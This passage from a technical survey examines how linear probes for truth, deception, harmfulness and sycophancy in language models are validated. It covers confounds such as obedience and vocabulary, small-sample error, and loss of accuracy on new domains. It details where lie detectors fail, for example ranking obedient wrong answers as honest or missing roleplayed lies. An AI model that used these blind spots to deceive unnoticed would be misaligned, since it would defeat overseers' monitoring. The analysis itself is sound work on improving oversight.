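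A true negated statement scores $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$, so the result depends on which part is longer. With lengths 2 and 1, the score is 3 and the detector still works on negated statements, but with equal lengths the score is 0 and the detector performs at chance. The validation AUROC is 1.0 in every case.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from statements on six topics. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements together. The flipping direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A direction trained only on affirmative statements did not accurately separate true from false negated statements, but Bürger and colleagues don't report that it reversed them. This result therefore looks more like the case with equal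 lengths than the one in the table.

Marks and Tegmark found all three cases in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the line from false to true ran in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. The two lines were perpendicular further up and aligned in later layers. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, these lines are $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, and their dot product is $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$. So the flipping part, $t_P$, would be longer in the early layers, and the general part, $t_G$, would be longer in the later ones. A developer who validated only on affirmative statements could not tell which of the three cases held in their chosen layer.

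The true and false statements about cities in this example are closely matched. They share a template and differ only in the name of a country. Even so, Bürger and colleagues found a problem besides negation. After removing both truth directions from the activations, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction that did so failed on other topics.

### Labels in the instruction and labels in the answer

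In Zou and colleagues' pairs for lying, both members contain the same true statement, and the label depends on the instruction. Any feature of the instruction can therefore reveal the label, including its vocabulary, the role it assigns, and whether the reply obeys it, since a true statement disobeys an instruction to lie. Pairs of true and false statements use the same instruction for both members, so its wording can't reveal the label, but the wording and probability of the answer still can.

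von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes of both kinds. They asked three models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave them 8,916 answers, true from the assistant and false from the personas. In one test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In another, both answers follow the persona's prompt, and only the answer can reveal it.

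A third test pairs a correct answer that disobeys an instruction with an incorrect answer that follows it. For example, if the task is to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the two answers might be (13) and [11].

The probes come from earlier work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use nearly the same instruction pairs as Zou and colleagues but fit them with logistic regression. Cooney and colleagues tell the model to be honest or deceptive, let it answer, and then read the activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?". Cundy and Gleave train on truthful and dishonest replies to the same context. The last probe in the table uses true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, which the model appears to state in a chat. The figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

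| Probe | Label lies in | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Correctness against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Zou and colleagues | Instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Instruction and answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | Answer | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
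| Cities and Spanish words | Answer | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |

The two probes with the label only in the answer lost almost nothing when the prompt stopped revealing the label. The other three lost between 0.1 and 0.6. How serious those losses are depends partly on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a flat-earther persona that says the Earth is round is not lying, but it is contradicting its own beliefs. A probe that flags this answer may be tracking the persona's honesty rather than the assistant's.

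That defence doesn't work for the bracket test, which involves no persona. All five probes scored far below chance, so they tended to rank an obedient wrong answer as more honest than a disobedient right one. Cundy and Gleave's probe, which did best under the persona's prompt, did worst here. Moving the label from the instruction to the answer removed one confound but left another. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty in training as one more rule to follow, so lies and broken rules look alike in the activations. The reason may be simpler for the instruction pairs, in which every "dishonest" example is a true statement that disobeys its instruction.

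Incentives raise the same problem when the label depends on the model's answer. Bürger and colleagues tested their truth directions on role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The model lied mostly when the scenario gave it a reason to, so a probe that detected incentives would have appeared to detect lies. They therefore checked the honest answers the model gave despite an incentive to lie, on which an incentive detector should score below 50%. A difference-of-means probe classified all of them correctly and logistic regression got 62%, but there were only six such answers, too few for a firm conclusion.

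### How much the choice of prompts matters

If the instructions determine what differs between the two members of a pair, changing the instructions should change the direction a great deal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this change in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They started from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, in which the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and then states a simple fact. They ignored the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe would have to rely on the effect of the prompt, not on whether the fact was true.

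They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception from a published taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, and seven were controls that targeted non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking. Another 34 varied the wording of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the rule for choosing tokens, and the layer.

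An analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in AUROC among these probes each choice explains. In Gemma, the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the token rule 0.6%. None of these explained the remaining 23.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained a similar 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The Gemma analysis covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including the first few layers would probably have increased the layer's share.

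They tested the probes on ten datasets in which models lie, bluff or hide what they can do. The standard prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the single probe that did best on a validation sample raised the mean to 0.721, and choosing the best taxonomy probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each best probe using the same test data they used to report its score. One of the ten datasets has only 54 examples, and the best of 16 probes on so few will look better than it is. They checked for this by choosing the best probe on one half of a dataset and ranking all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with the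 two or three expected by chance. So matching a probe to a type of deception helps, though probably by less than 0.108.

Natarajan and colleagues take the 70.6% as a sign that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. They argue that changing the prompt changes the intent, whereas changing the facts changes only the content. But the result would be the same if the probes had learned something other than intent. Subtraction removes most of what the shared fact contributes, whatever the direction represents. The remaining difference comes from the prompt pair, and it includes the vocabulary, the role and the disobedience as well as the intended deception.

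The correlations between the probes' scores are better evidence. Six probes from differently worded prompts, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave strongly correlated scores (0.85 on average). The seven control probes formed a separate group. Several kinds of deceptive instruction must therefore have something in common that persists when the wording changes, and it can reasonably be called intent.

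Natarajan and colleagues' own examples also fit the idea that obedience is mixed in. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. When a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, the probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. A probe for outright lies classified the same reply correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found much the same failure with the brackets.

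### A high score from an untrained network

In the deception studies, the researchers kept one part of each pair constant. But researchers who study harmful requests often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so any difference between the datasets can end up in the direction. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), examined how this affects the scores during training. They used 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each version, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

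The AUROC was already around 0.9 or above near initialisation and stayed high throughout, although they had expected it to rise as the model learned. A network with random weights has not learned anything about harm, but it assigns a different random vector to each token, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts by their words alone if the words differ enough. Maruyama and Pace suspected this shortcut.

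To test it, they asked a language model to rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping the meaning. For some categories, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the top even in the untrained network, so the rewriting had left some other cue in place. In the finished chat model, scores on the reworded prompts were high again, so it seems to have learned something about harm that doesn't depend on specific words.

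They also tested the directions out of distribution, on datasets that Wang and colleagues had assembled. With harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct and several unrelated harmless sets, some early versions of the model still scored unexpectedly high, although none of these prompts came from the training data. The results made more sense on prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench whose harmless counterparts keep the original sentence and replace only the harmful content. Here the untrained network's AUROC ranged from chance to somewhat above it (roughly 0.5 to 0.7, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace), and AUROC rose more or less steadily with training. When the harmless counterparts were also paraphrased, early versions scored high again because the harmful and harmless prompts now differed in sentence structure.

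The shortcut doesn't affect every concept equally. A truth direction fitted on the statements about cities, which all follow one template, did not start with a near-perfect score, though its score rose quickly. Maruyama and Pace think this contrast is due more to the datasets than to the concepts. They call the work exploratory, and it covers a single model. It also leaves open how much the finished model's direction relies on words. The untrained network's results show that words are enough for a high score, but a trained model could reach the same score using either words or something better.

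### Control checks

The easiest way to look for such shortcuts is to train a text-only classifier to predict the labels from word counts, using the same split into training and held-out examples. This doesn't require running the language model. If the classifier reaches 0.99 accuracy, a direction's 0.99 is no evidence that the model represents the concept. A score near chance rules out simple differences in vocabulary, but not differences in word order or tone. The check is of little use for instruction pairs. The classifier must score exactly 0.5 if it is given only the replies, which are identical, and it will score 1.0 if it is also given the instructions, because the word "deceptive" identifies the label.

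A similar test within the model is to fit a direction at the embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward block has run. Each activation there depends only on its own token, so an average over the text is in effect a weighted word count. The result depends on how the activations are pooled. If only the last token is used and every statement ends in a full stop, all the activations are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 however much the vocabulary differs.

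An untrained model can expose more confounds, because its attention blocks still mix information between positions, though randomly. Traces of the instruction therefore reach the tokens of the reply, so this check is useful for instruction pairs too. A high score means that the labels can be recovered without anything the model learned in training. A low score doesn't rule out confounds, since some are themselves learned. For example, an untrained model hasn't learned to obey instructions, so this check could not have revealed the problem that von Klinski and colleagues found.

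Shuffling the labels can reveal errors in the procedure, but not confounds in the prompt pairs. Maruyama and Pace randomly reassigned the harmful and harmless labels in the training data 20 times, refitted the direction each time, and got a mean AUROC of 0.512 on the correctly labelled test set. A mean well above 0.5 would have suggested an error, such as test examples leaking into training. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as thoroughly as their link to the concept, so even a badly confounded dataset would give a mean near 0.5. In later versions of the model, single runs with random labels scored very high or very low by chance, so one shuffled run is weak evidence, and the spread across runs is also worth reporting.

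These four checks can show that a dataset allows a shortcut or that the procedure is broken, but they can't show whether the finished direction relies on the shortcut. Finding that out requires testing the direction on items where the confound no longer matches the concept, such as negated statements, reworded prompts or correct answers in the wrong brackets. An AUROC well below 0.5 is the clearest result, because it means the direction tracks something that the change has reversed. A fall to 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may not process the new items correctly.

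Such a test checks only for a confound that someone has already thought of, and the edit can introduce a new one, as the paraphrased prompts did. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three such tests, which set truth against obedience, against the probability of the answer, and against what a persona privately believes. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three with nearly perfect scores. But when true and false answers both followed a persona's prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that it probably tracks another confound that they have not identified.

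## What a validation score measures

The second premise of the argument is that a high score on held-out source data shows that a direction tracks the concept. What the score estimates is narrower than that. Write $P$ for the source distribution, the process that produced the source data with its templates, topics and labels. The validation AUROC of a direction $v$ is an estimate of

$$A_P(v) = \Pr\big[\,v\cdot h(X^+) > v\cdot h(X^-)\,\big],$$

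where $X^+$ and $X^-$ are random texts from $P$ with a positive and a negative label. The concept enters this formula only through the labels, so any direction that orders the texts as the labels do gets the same score.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares a held-out test to a contract that covers only a predictor's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment, such data would be more unfinished facts from the same collection under the same two system prompts. Because the score is an aggregate, a direction that always misses one kind of lie can still have an AUROC of 0.98 if that kind makes up 2% of the deceptive texts.

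### Sampling error in a perfect score

Even within the source domain, a validation set is only a sample. Suppose a detector makes no errors on 60 independent examples. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$, which is 4.6% when $p$ is 5%. The result therefore rules out error rates of 5% or more at 95% confidence, but not an error rate of 4%.

Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for other sample sizes gives roughly $p = 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for trials of more than 30 people in which nobody has a given side effect. By the same rule, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent examples without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

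Published error bars can understate this uncertainty. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes have a held-out AUROC of 1.000, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00. Bajwa and Poesio computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new test sets at random from the examples in the original one and scoring the probe on each. If a probe's scores perfectly separate the two classes in the original set, they also do so in every new set, so the interval has no width.

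The held-out set contained about 61 facts, each in an honest and a deceptive version. By the rule of three, the probes could still rank the two versions in the wrong order for up to 5% of new facts. The AUROC compares every deceptive text with every honest one, which makes 3,721 comparisons. These all reuse the same 61 facts, so dividing 3 by 3,721 would make the result look about 60 times more precise than it is.

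The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy, $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$, also gives zero when every answer is right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals from this formula that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, both of which give a lower limit of about 94% for 61 correct out of 61. (The rule of three gives 95% because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.)

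The uncertainty grows if a developer tries many candidate directions and reports the best score. If the directions from 32 layers all have a true error rate of 5%, each has a 4.6% chance of a perfect score on 60 examples. If their errors were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one scored perfectly. Directions at neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, which lowers this chance, but the best score is still too high on average. Bajwa and Poesio avoid the problem by choosing the layer on the training facts and reporting scores on the held-out ones.

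### Pairs, topics and dialogues

The calculations so far assume that examples are independent, which is rarely true in contrastive datasets. Suppose a validation set has 10 topics with 10 statements each, and a detector gets every statement right in 8 topics and every statement wrong in the other 2. Its accuracy is 80%. The usual formula, applied to 100 statements, gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. But the statements within each topic are all right or all wrong together, so there are only 10 independent results, and the standard error should be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10}$, or 12.6 points.

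A clustered standard error makes this correction. Score each example 1 if the detector gets it right and 0 if not, and let $r_i$ be that score minus the overall accuracy. The formula adds up the $r_i$ within each group $g$ before squaring, so the total grows when examples in a group tend to be right or wrong together:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g} r_i\Big)^2}.$$ In the example, the formula gives 12.6 points exactly. Real corrections can be as large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same item are more than three times the usual ones.

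The formula fails for perfect scores, because every $r_i$ is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable for small datasets, and of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width. A cautious alternative is to count groups instead of examples. If 60 statements come from 12 templates and the detector tends to get a whole template right or wrong, a perfect score amounts to 12 successes. Solving $(1-p)^{12} = 0.05$ then gives an upper limit of 22% on the error rate for new templates, whereas treating all 60 statements as independent would give 5%.

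Grouping also matters when researchers split the data. Suppose a random split puts the honest version of a fact about Pluto in the training set and the deceptive version in the held-out set. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may partly learn that text about Pluto is honest, which makes it more likely to misclassify the held-out version and so makes the validation score too low. With dialogues, the score can be too high. If some turns of a deceptive conversation about insurance are in the training set and others are in the held-out set, all with the same label, a probe can classify the held-out turns correctly by recognising insurance rather than deception.

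The remedy is to keep each pair, topic or dialogue on one side of the split. Bajwa and Poesio do this with their facts. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) keeps examples from the same question together, and its bootstrap draws whole questions instead of single examples. Its main results use a range of layers fixed in advance. It treats results from the best-scoring layer as descriptive only, and notes that their intervals aren't adjusted for choosing that layer by its score.

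How the researchers group the data before splitting it determines what the validation score estimates. If all examples of a fact stay on the same side of the split, the score estimates performance on new facts with the same prompts. Grouping by template instead gives an estimate of performance on new templates. Bajwa and Poesio's 306 pairs all use the same two system prompts, so no split of these data can test whether the direction would still work under a different instruction. This is a serious gap because the choice of prompt pair explained about 70% of the variation between probes in Natarajan and colleagues' work.

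### Saturation

When several candidates reach the maximum score, the score can't rank them. This problem, called saturation, starts before the scores are exactly equal. In Bajwa and Poesio's layer search for deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13.

Cross-validation splits the training data into parts and scores each part with a direction fitted on the others. This one used five parts of about 49 facts each. If a single deceptive transcript scored below all 49 honest ones in its part, the AUROC for that part would be 0.980 and the average over the five would be 0.996. So one transcript out of 490 could account for the entire difference between the best layers and the worst of these ten.

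Candidates with similar AUROCs sometimes differ more on a stricter measure, such as the share of positive texts caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. On Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.968 with last-token pooling and 0.993 with mean pooling. At 1% false alarms, it caught 68.4% of the high-stakes texts with last-token pooling and 86.2% with mean pooling. They couldn't calculate this share for the held-out deception data, which include fewer than 100 honest texts, because a single false alarm would exceed 1%.

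A developer could also break ties by collecting more source data or by choosing the candidate with the widest gap between the two classes. Both methods rank candidates only by how well they separate the source data, and a confound can widen the gap as easily as the concept can.

### Separating points in many dimensions

A perfect score on the training set means even less than one on held-out data. Three points in a plane, if they aren't on one line, have eight possible labellings with two classes, and a straight line can separate the classes in all eight. With four points, a line can separate at most 14 of the 16 labellings. Thomas Cover proved the general result in 1965. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions (roughly, with no accidental alignments), the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

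$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

When $N$ is at most $d+1$, a flat boundary can separate all $2^N$ possible labellings of $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and Bajwa and Poesio trained on about 490 transcripts. If someone labelled each transcript by coin toss, some direction would still separate the two labels perfectly, as long as the activations were in general position. With 7,000 points, a flat boundary could still separate almost any labelling. The share of labellings it can separate falls to half at 8,194 points.

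Held-out data are a much harder test, because a direction fitted to random labels does no better than chance on new pairs. A direction unrelated to the labels would have a 1 in $2^{61}$ chance, or about one in two billion billion, of ordering all 61 held-out pairs correctly. A high held-out score therefore shows that the labels follow some regularity and that the direction captures it, but not what the regularity is.

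Bajwa and Poesio designed their sycophancy data to limit how well a probe can score by detecting agreement alone. A professor states a belief, and the assistant's reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false one. However, 29% of the candid examples are replies that agree with a true belief. A probe that detected only agreement would tie on 29% of the comparisons between sycophantic and candid replies and get the rest right, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. All five probes scored between 0.928 and 0.976 on held-out data, so they must detect more than agreement.

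Every sycophantic reply in these data is false, and every candid reply is true. A probe that detected only false statements, not deference to the user, could therefore score 1.000. Ruling out this possibility would require sycophantic replies that are true or candid replies that are false, and the source data contain neither.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They distinguish this from an older explanation of failure, in which the best predictor for the training data needs a misleading feature. They illustrate the older explanation with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected judgements based partly on information that wasn't in the image, so a classifier that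 ignored them would have scored lower. In the underspecified case, a good predictor scores as high as the bad ones, so the procedure may return a bad one instead.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early data determine only this growth rate. It is 0.3 for a transmission rate of 0.5 and a duration of 5 days, and also for a transmission rate of 0.4 and a duration of 10 days. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits that match the observed infections identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

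They also tested linear predictors of eye pressure, based on genetic data from the UK Biobank. Many genetic variants occur in clusters so strongly correlated that it hardly matters which one the predictor uses. They built 1,000 predictors by picking different variants from each cluster, and all 1,000 did about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a predictor's rank on the British data barely predicted its rank on the other group. The predictor built with a standard selection rule did slightly better than most on the British data and no better than the rest on the other group.

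Language model activations are prone to the same problem, since they have thousands of correlated dimensions and the datasets are small. If the concept vector $c$ and a consistent confound $k$ are perpendicular and there is little noise, then $c$, $k$ and $c + k$ all separate the source data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues found an extreme version of this in a mathematical analysis of simple neural networks. Two networks that differed only in their random weights had the same error on the training distribution but computed nearly unrelated functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, tripled that error and had little effect on the other network.

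They test for underspecification by checking whether equally good predictors perform differently on new data, rather than all getting worse together. By this test, underspecification explains only a small part of the loss in Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment. The three probes that scored 1.000 on held-out facts scored 0.654, 0.657 and 0.706 on the roleplayed lies. Each lost about 0.3 or more, while the best and worst differed by only 0.052, so choosing the best one could have recovered little of the loss. However, all three share the same layer and prompt pair, and a wider set of candidates might have varied more.

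### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what else has to be true for a low source error to guarantee a low target error. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear classifiers, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

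$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Half the divergence, $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, is the largest possible difference between the domains in how often two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. It depends on the texts but not on their labels. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$ that a single classifier $h^*$ can achieve.

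The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target domain. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source domain plus half the divergence. Their rate of disagreement in the source domain is at most the sum of their error rates there.

If the source error is zero, the other two terms are unaffected, and either one can allow the detector to fail completely. The statements with and without "not" from the previous section illustrate both cases:

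| | Affirmative statements (source) | Negated statements (target) | Best linear classifier for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | True at (1, 2), false at (−1, −2) | True at (1, −2), false at (−1, 2) | No errors |
| Second model | True at (0, 2), false at (0, −2) | True at (0, −2), false at (0, 2) | Wrong in one domain whenever it is right in the other |

In both models, a detector that uses the difference of means has a perfect validation score, with a source error of 0, but a target error of 1. In the first model, a detector that uses the direction $(1, 0)$ works in both domains, so $\lambda$ is 0. It agrees with the difference-of-means detector on every affirmative statement and disagrees on every negated one, which makes half the divergence 1. In the second model, the activations are in the same two places in both domains, so the divergence is 0. But the labels are swapped, so no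 classifier does well on both domains and $\lambda$ is 1. Choosing a better direction would therefore fix the detector only in the first model.

More source data would not shrink either term. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a related bound in which the number of source examples affects only the error from learning from a finite sample, not the terms for changes in the labelling rule and in the inputs.

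The bound is also hard to use as a numerical guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. With a few hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions, Cover's theorem implies that a linear classifier can do this perfectly even if the two domains are identical. The estimated divergence then reaches its maximum, and the bound allows any error rate. A developer would need more than 200 million unlabelled texts from each domain to reduce the sampling term to 0.1 for linear classifiers in 4,096 dimensions.

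### What a low score shows

Validation does better as a way to reject candidates. If a direction tracks deception, and the source data contain correctly labelled examples of deception, it ought to separate them. A direction that can't do so has little claim to work elsewhere. Ben-David and colleagues' proof works equally well with the domains exchanged, so it also gives a lower limit on target error:

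$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\ge\; \varepsilon_S(h) - \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) - \lambda.$$

If a detector has a source error of 0.4 and the other two terms add up to 0.1, its target error is at least 0.3. When the domains are similar and one classifier suits both, target error is close to source error. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small $\lambda$ the most relevant case for adapting a classifier to a new domain. When the domains are very different, neither the lower nor the upper limit is informative, and whether to reject a detector for a low validation score depends on whether the source data are a fair test.

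In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens in a training example were formatting tokens that were the same in both classes. These diluted the average over tokens until Bajwa and Poesio removed them. A low validation score before that step would have reflected the averaging, not the model's representation of high stakes.

Wrong labels also lower the score of a good detector. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the labels in each class is wrong at random, and that the classes are the same size. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ then has an expected score of

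$$A_{\text{observed}} = (1 - 2\eta)A + \eta.$$

With 20% of the labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.80 and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.74. A cutoff of 0.85 would reject both. The better detector still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so sampling error can more easily reverse the order.

Systematic labelling errors can lead a developer who relies on validation scores to choose the wrong direction. Suppose the goal is to detect deception, but researchers label every reply by its instruction, and the model obeys the instruction to deceive only 80% of the time. A direction that detects the instruction scores 1.000. A direction that detects actual deception scores only $0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.90$, because it ties on the 20% of "deceptive" replies that are really honest.

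## How much detection is lost on new domains

The third premise is that a direction that tracks a concept in the source domain also tracks it in new domains. Testing this requires labelled data from the new domain, so the evidence comes from researchers who had such data. Their results range from almost no loss in detection to detectors that give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

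### Two measures of loss

Write $A_S(v)$ for the AUROC of a direction $v$ on held-out source data and $A_T(v)$ for its AUROC on target data. The obvious measure of loss is the drop from one to the other. A second measure needs a target-trained comparison, a probe $v_T$ that researchers fit on labelled target examples and test on other target examples, using the same model, layer and pooling. The gap is the difference between its score and that of the source direction:

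$$\text{drop} = A_S(v) - A_T(v), \qquad \text{gap} = A_T(v_T) - A_T(v).$$

Suppose a direction scores 0.99 in the source domain and 0.70 in the target domain, a drop of 0.29. If a probe trained on the target domain scores 0.98 there, the gap between the probe and the source direction is 0.28. The activations contain the information a detector needs, but the source direction misses most of it. If the probe scores only 0.72, the gap is 0.02, and a better source direction of the same kind could hardly do better. The target is hard, perhaps because many of its labels are wrong, because pooling dilutes the relevant tokens, or because the model doesn't represent the concept there. Since the drop is the same in both cases, only the gap can distinguish poor transfer from a hard target.

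Most published results give only the drop. The gap to a target-trained probe is also an imperfect measure, because that probe isn't a true ceiling and may score too low when it has few labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes trained on both synthetic source data and up to 256 target examples did better than probes trained on the target examples alone. Using the target-only probes as the ceiling would therefore have understated how well a probe can do with those activations.

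A target-trained probe can also score too high. If every deceptive reply in the target data happens to be longer than every honest one, the probe can reach 1.0 by detecting length. The gap then overstates the loss in detection, because part of it comes from the source direction not picking up on length.

### Kinds of shift

A target domain can differ from the source domain in several ways:

| What changes | Source domain | Target domain |
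|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lies about planets | Lies about medicines |
| Format | Single statements | Conversations with several turns |
| Length | Replies of 10 tokens | Prompts of 900,000 tokens |
| Language | English | Hindi |
| How the concept is realised | A system prompt orders the lie | A character lies to get something |

Real targets usually combine these changes. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on roleplay scenarios that differ from the training facts in everything but language. In the examples they print, they apply the probe to 7 tokens of a training reply and 83 tokens of a deceptive roleplay reply. A low score on such a target doesn't show which change caused detection to fail.

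Language is the least understood of the five. The synthetic prompts in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* vary in language as well as in tone, length and style, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of a new language on detection. The other experiments in this section don't isolate it either.

### Three behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter model

Bajwa and Poesio ran the same tests for three concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. At those layers, cross-validated AUROC on the training data was 1.000, 0.949 and 0.940, respectively. Each column below gives AUROCs for one dataset.

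| Probe | Deception, held-out | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High-stakes, held-out | Anthropic-HH | Sycophancy, held-out | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean pooling | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
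| Logistic regression, mean pooling | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

On AI Liar, three of the five deception probes lost less than 0.03 and a fourth gained slightly. The dataset has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The assistant's answer is identical in both, and only the system prompt differs. In one scenario, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. This is false in the deceptive version, where, according to the system prompt, the shirt is cotton.

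So the probes still worked on new topics, longer answers and prompts that don't simply order the assistant to deceive. But in the target data, as in the training data, the label depends on the system prompt and can't be determined from the text of the answer. The cotton example also contains a confound. Only the deceptive prompt says that the assistant badly needs a high reward and will get one by selling the shirt, which makes that prompt 26 tokens longer. A probe could respond to the pressure to sell rather than to the false answer. The results are also less precise than those on the larger datasets because there are only 54 examples.

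On Roleplaying, the label depends on the answer instead. For example, a student who missed a deadline through bad planning either admits it to the teacher or falsely blames a grandmother's surgery, and the system prompt is the same in both cases. The probes lost between 0.28 and 0.44, and the best of them reached 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the two datasets gave such different results because the deception is in a different place in each. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in reply length, with Roleplaying's replies more than twice as long in the printed examples.

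For high-stakes situations, the source data are single messages that a language model wrote, and the target data are real conversations between people and an assistant, from Anthropic-HH. Every probe lost between 0.20 and 0.28 AUROC. The three probes that use all the tokens scored highest, from 0.737 to 0.774, whereas the two last-token probes scored 0.686 and 0.687. A conversation can become high-stakes at any turn, so the last token may reflect too little of the conversation.

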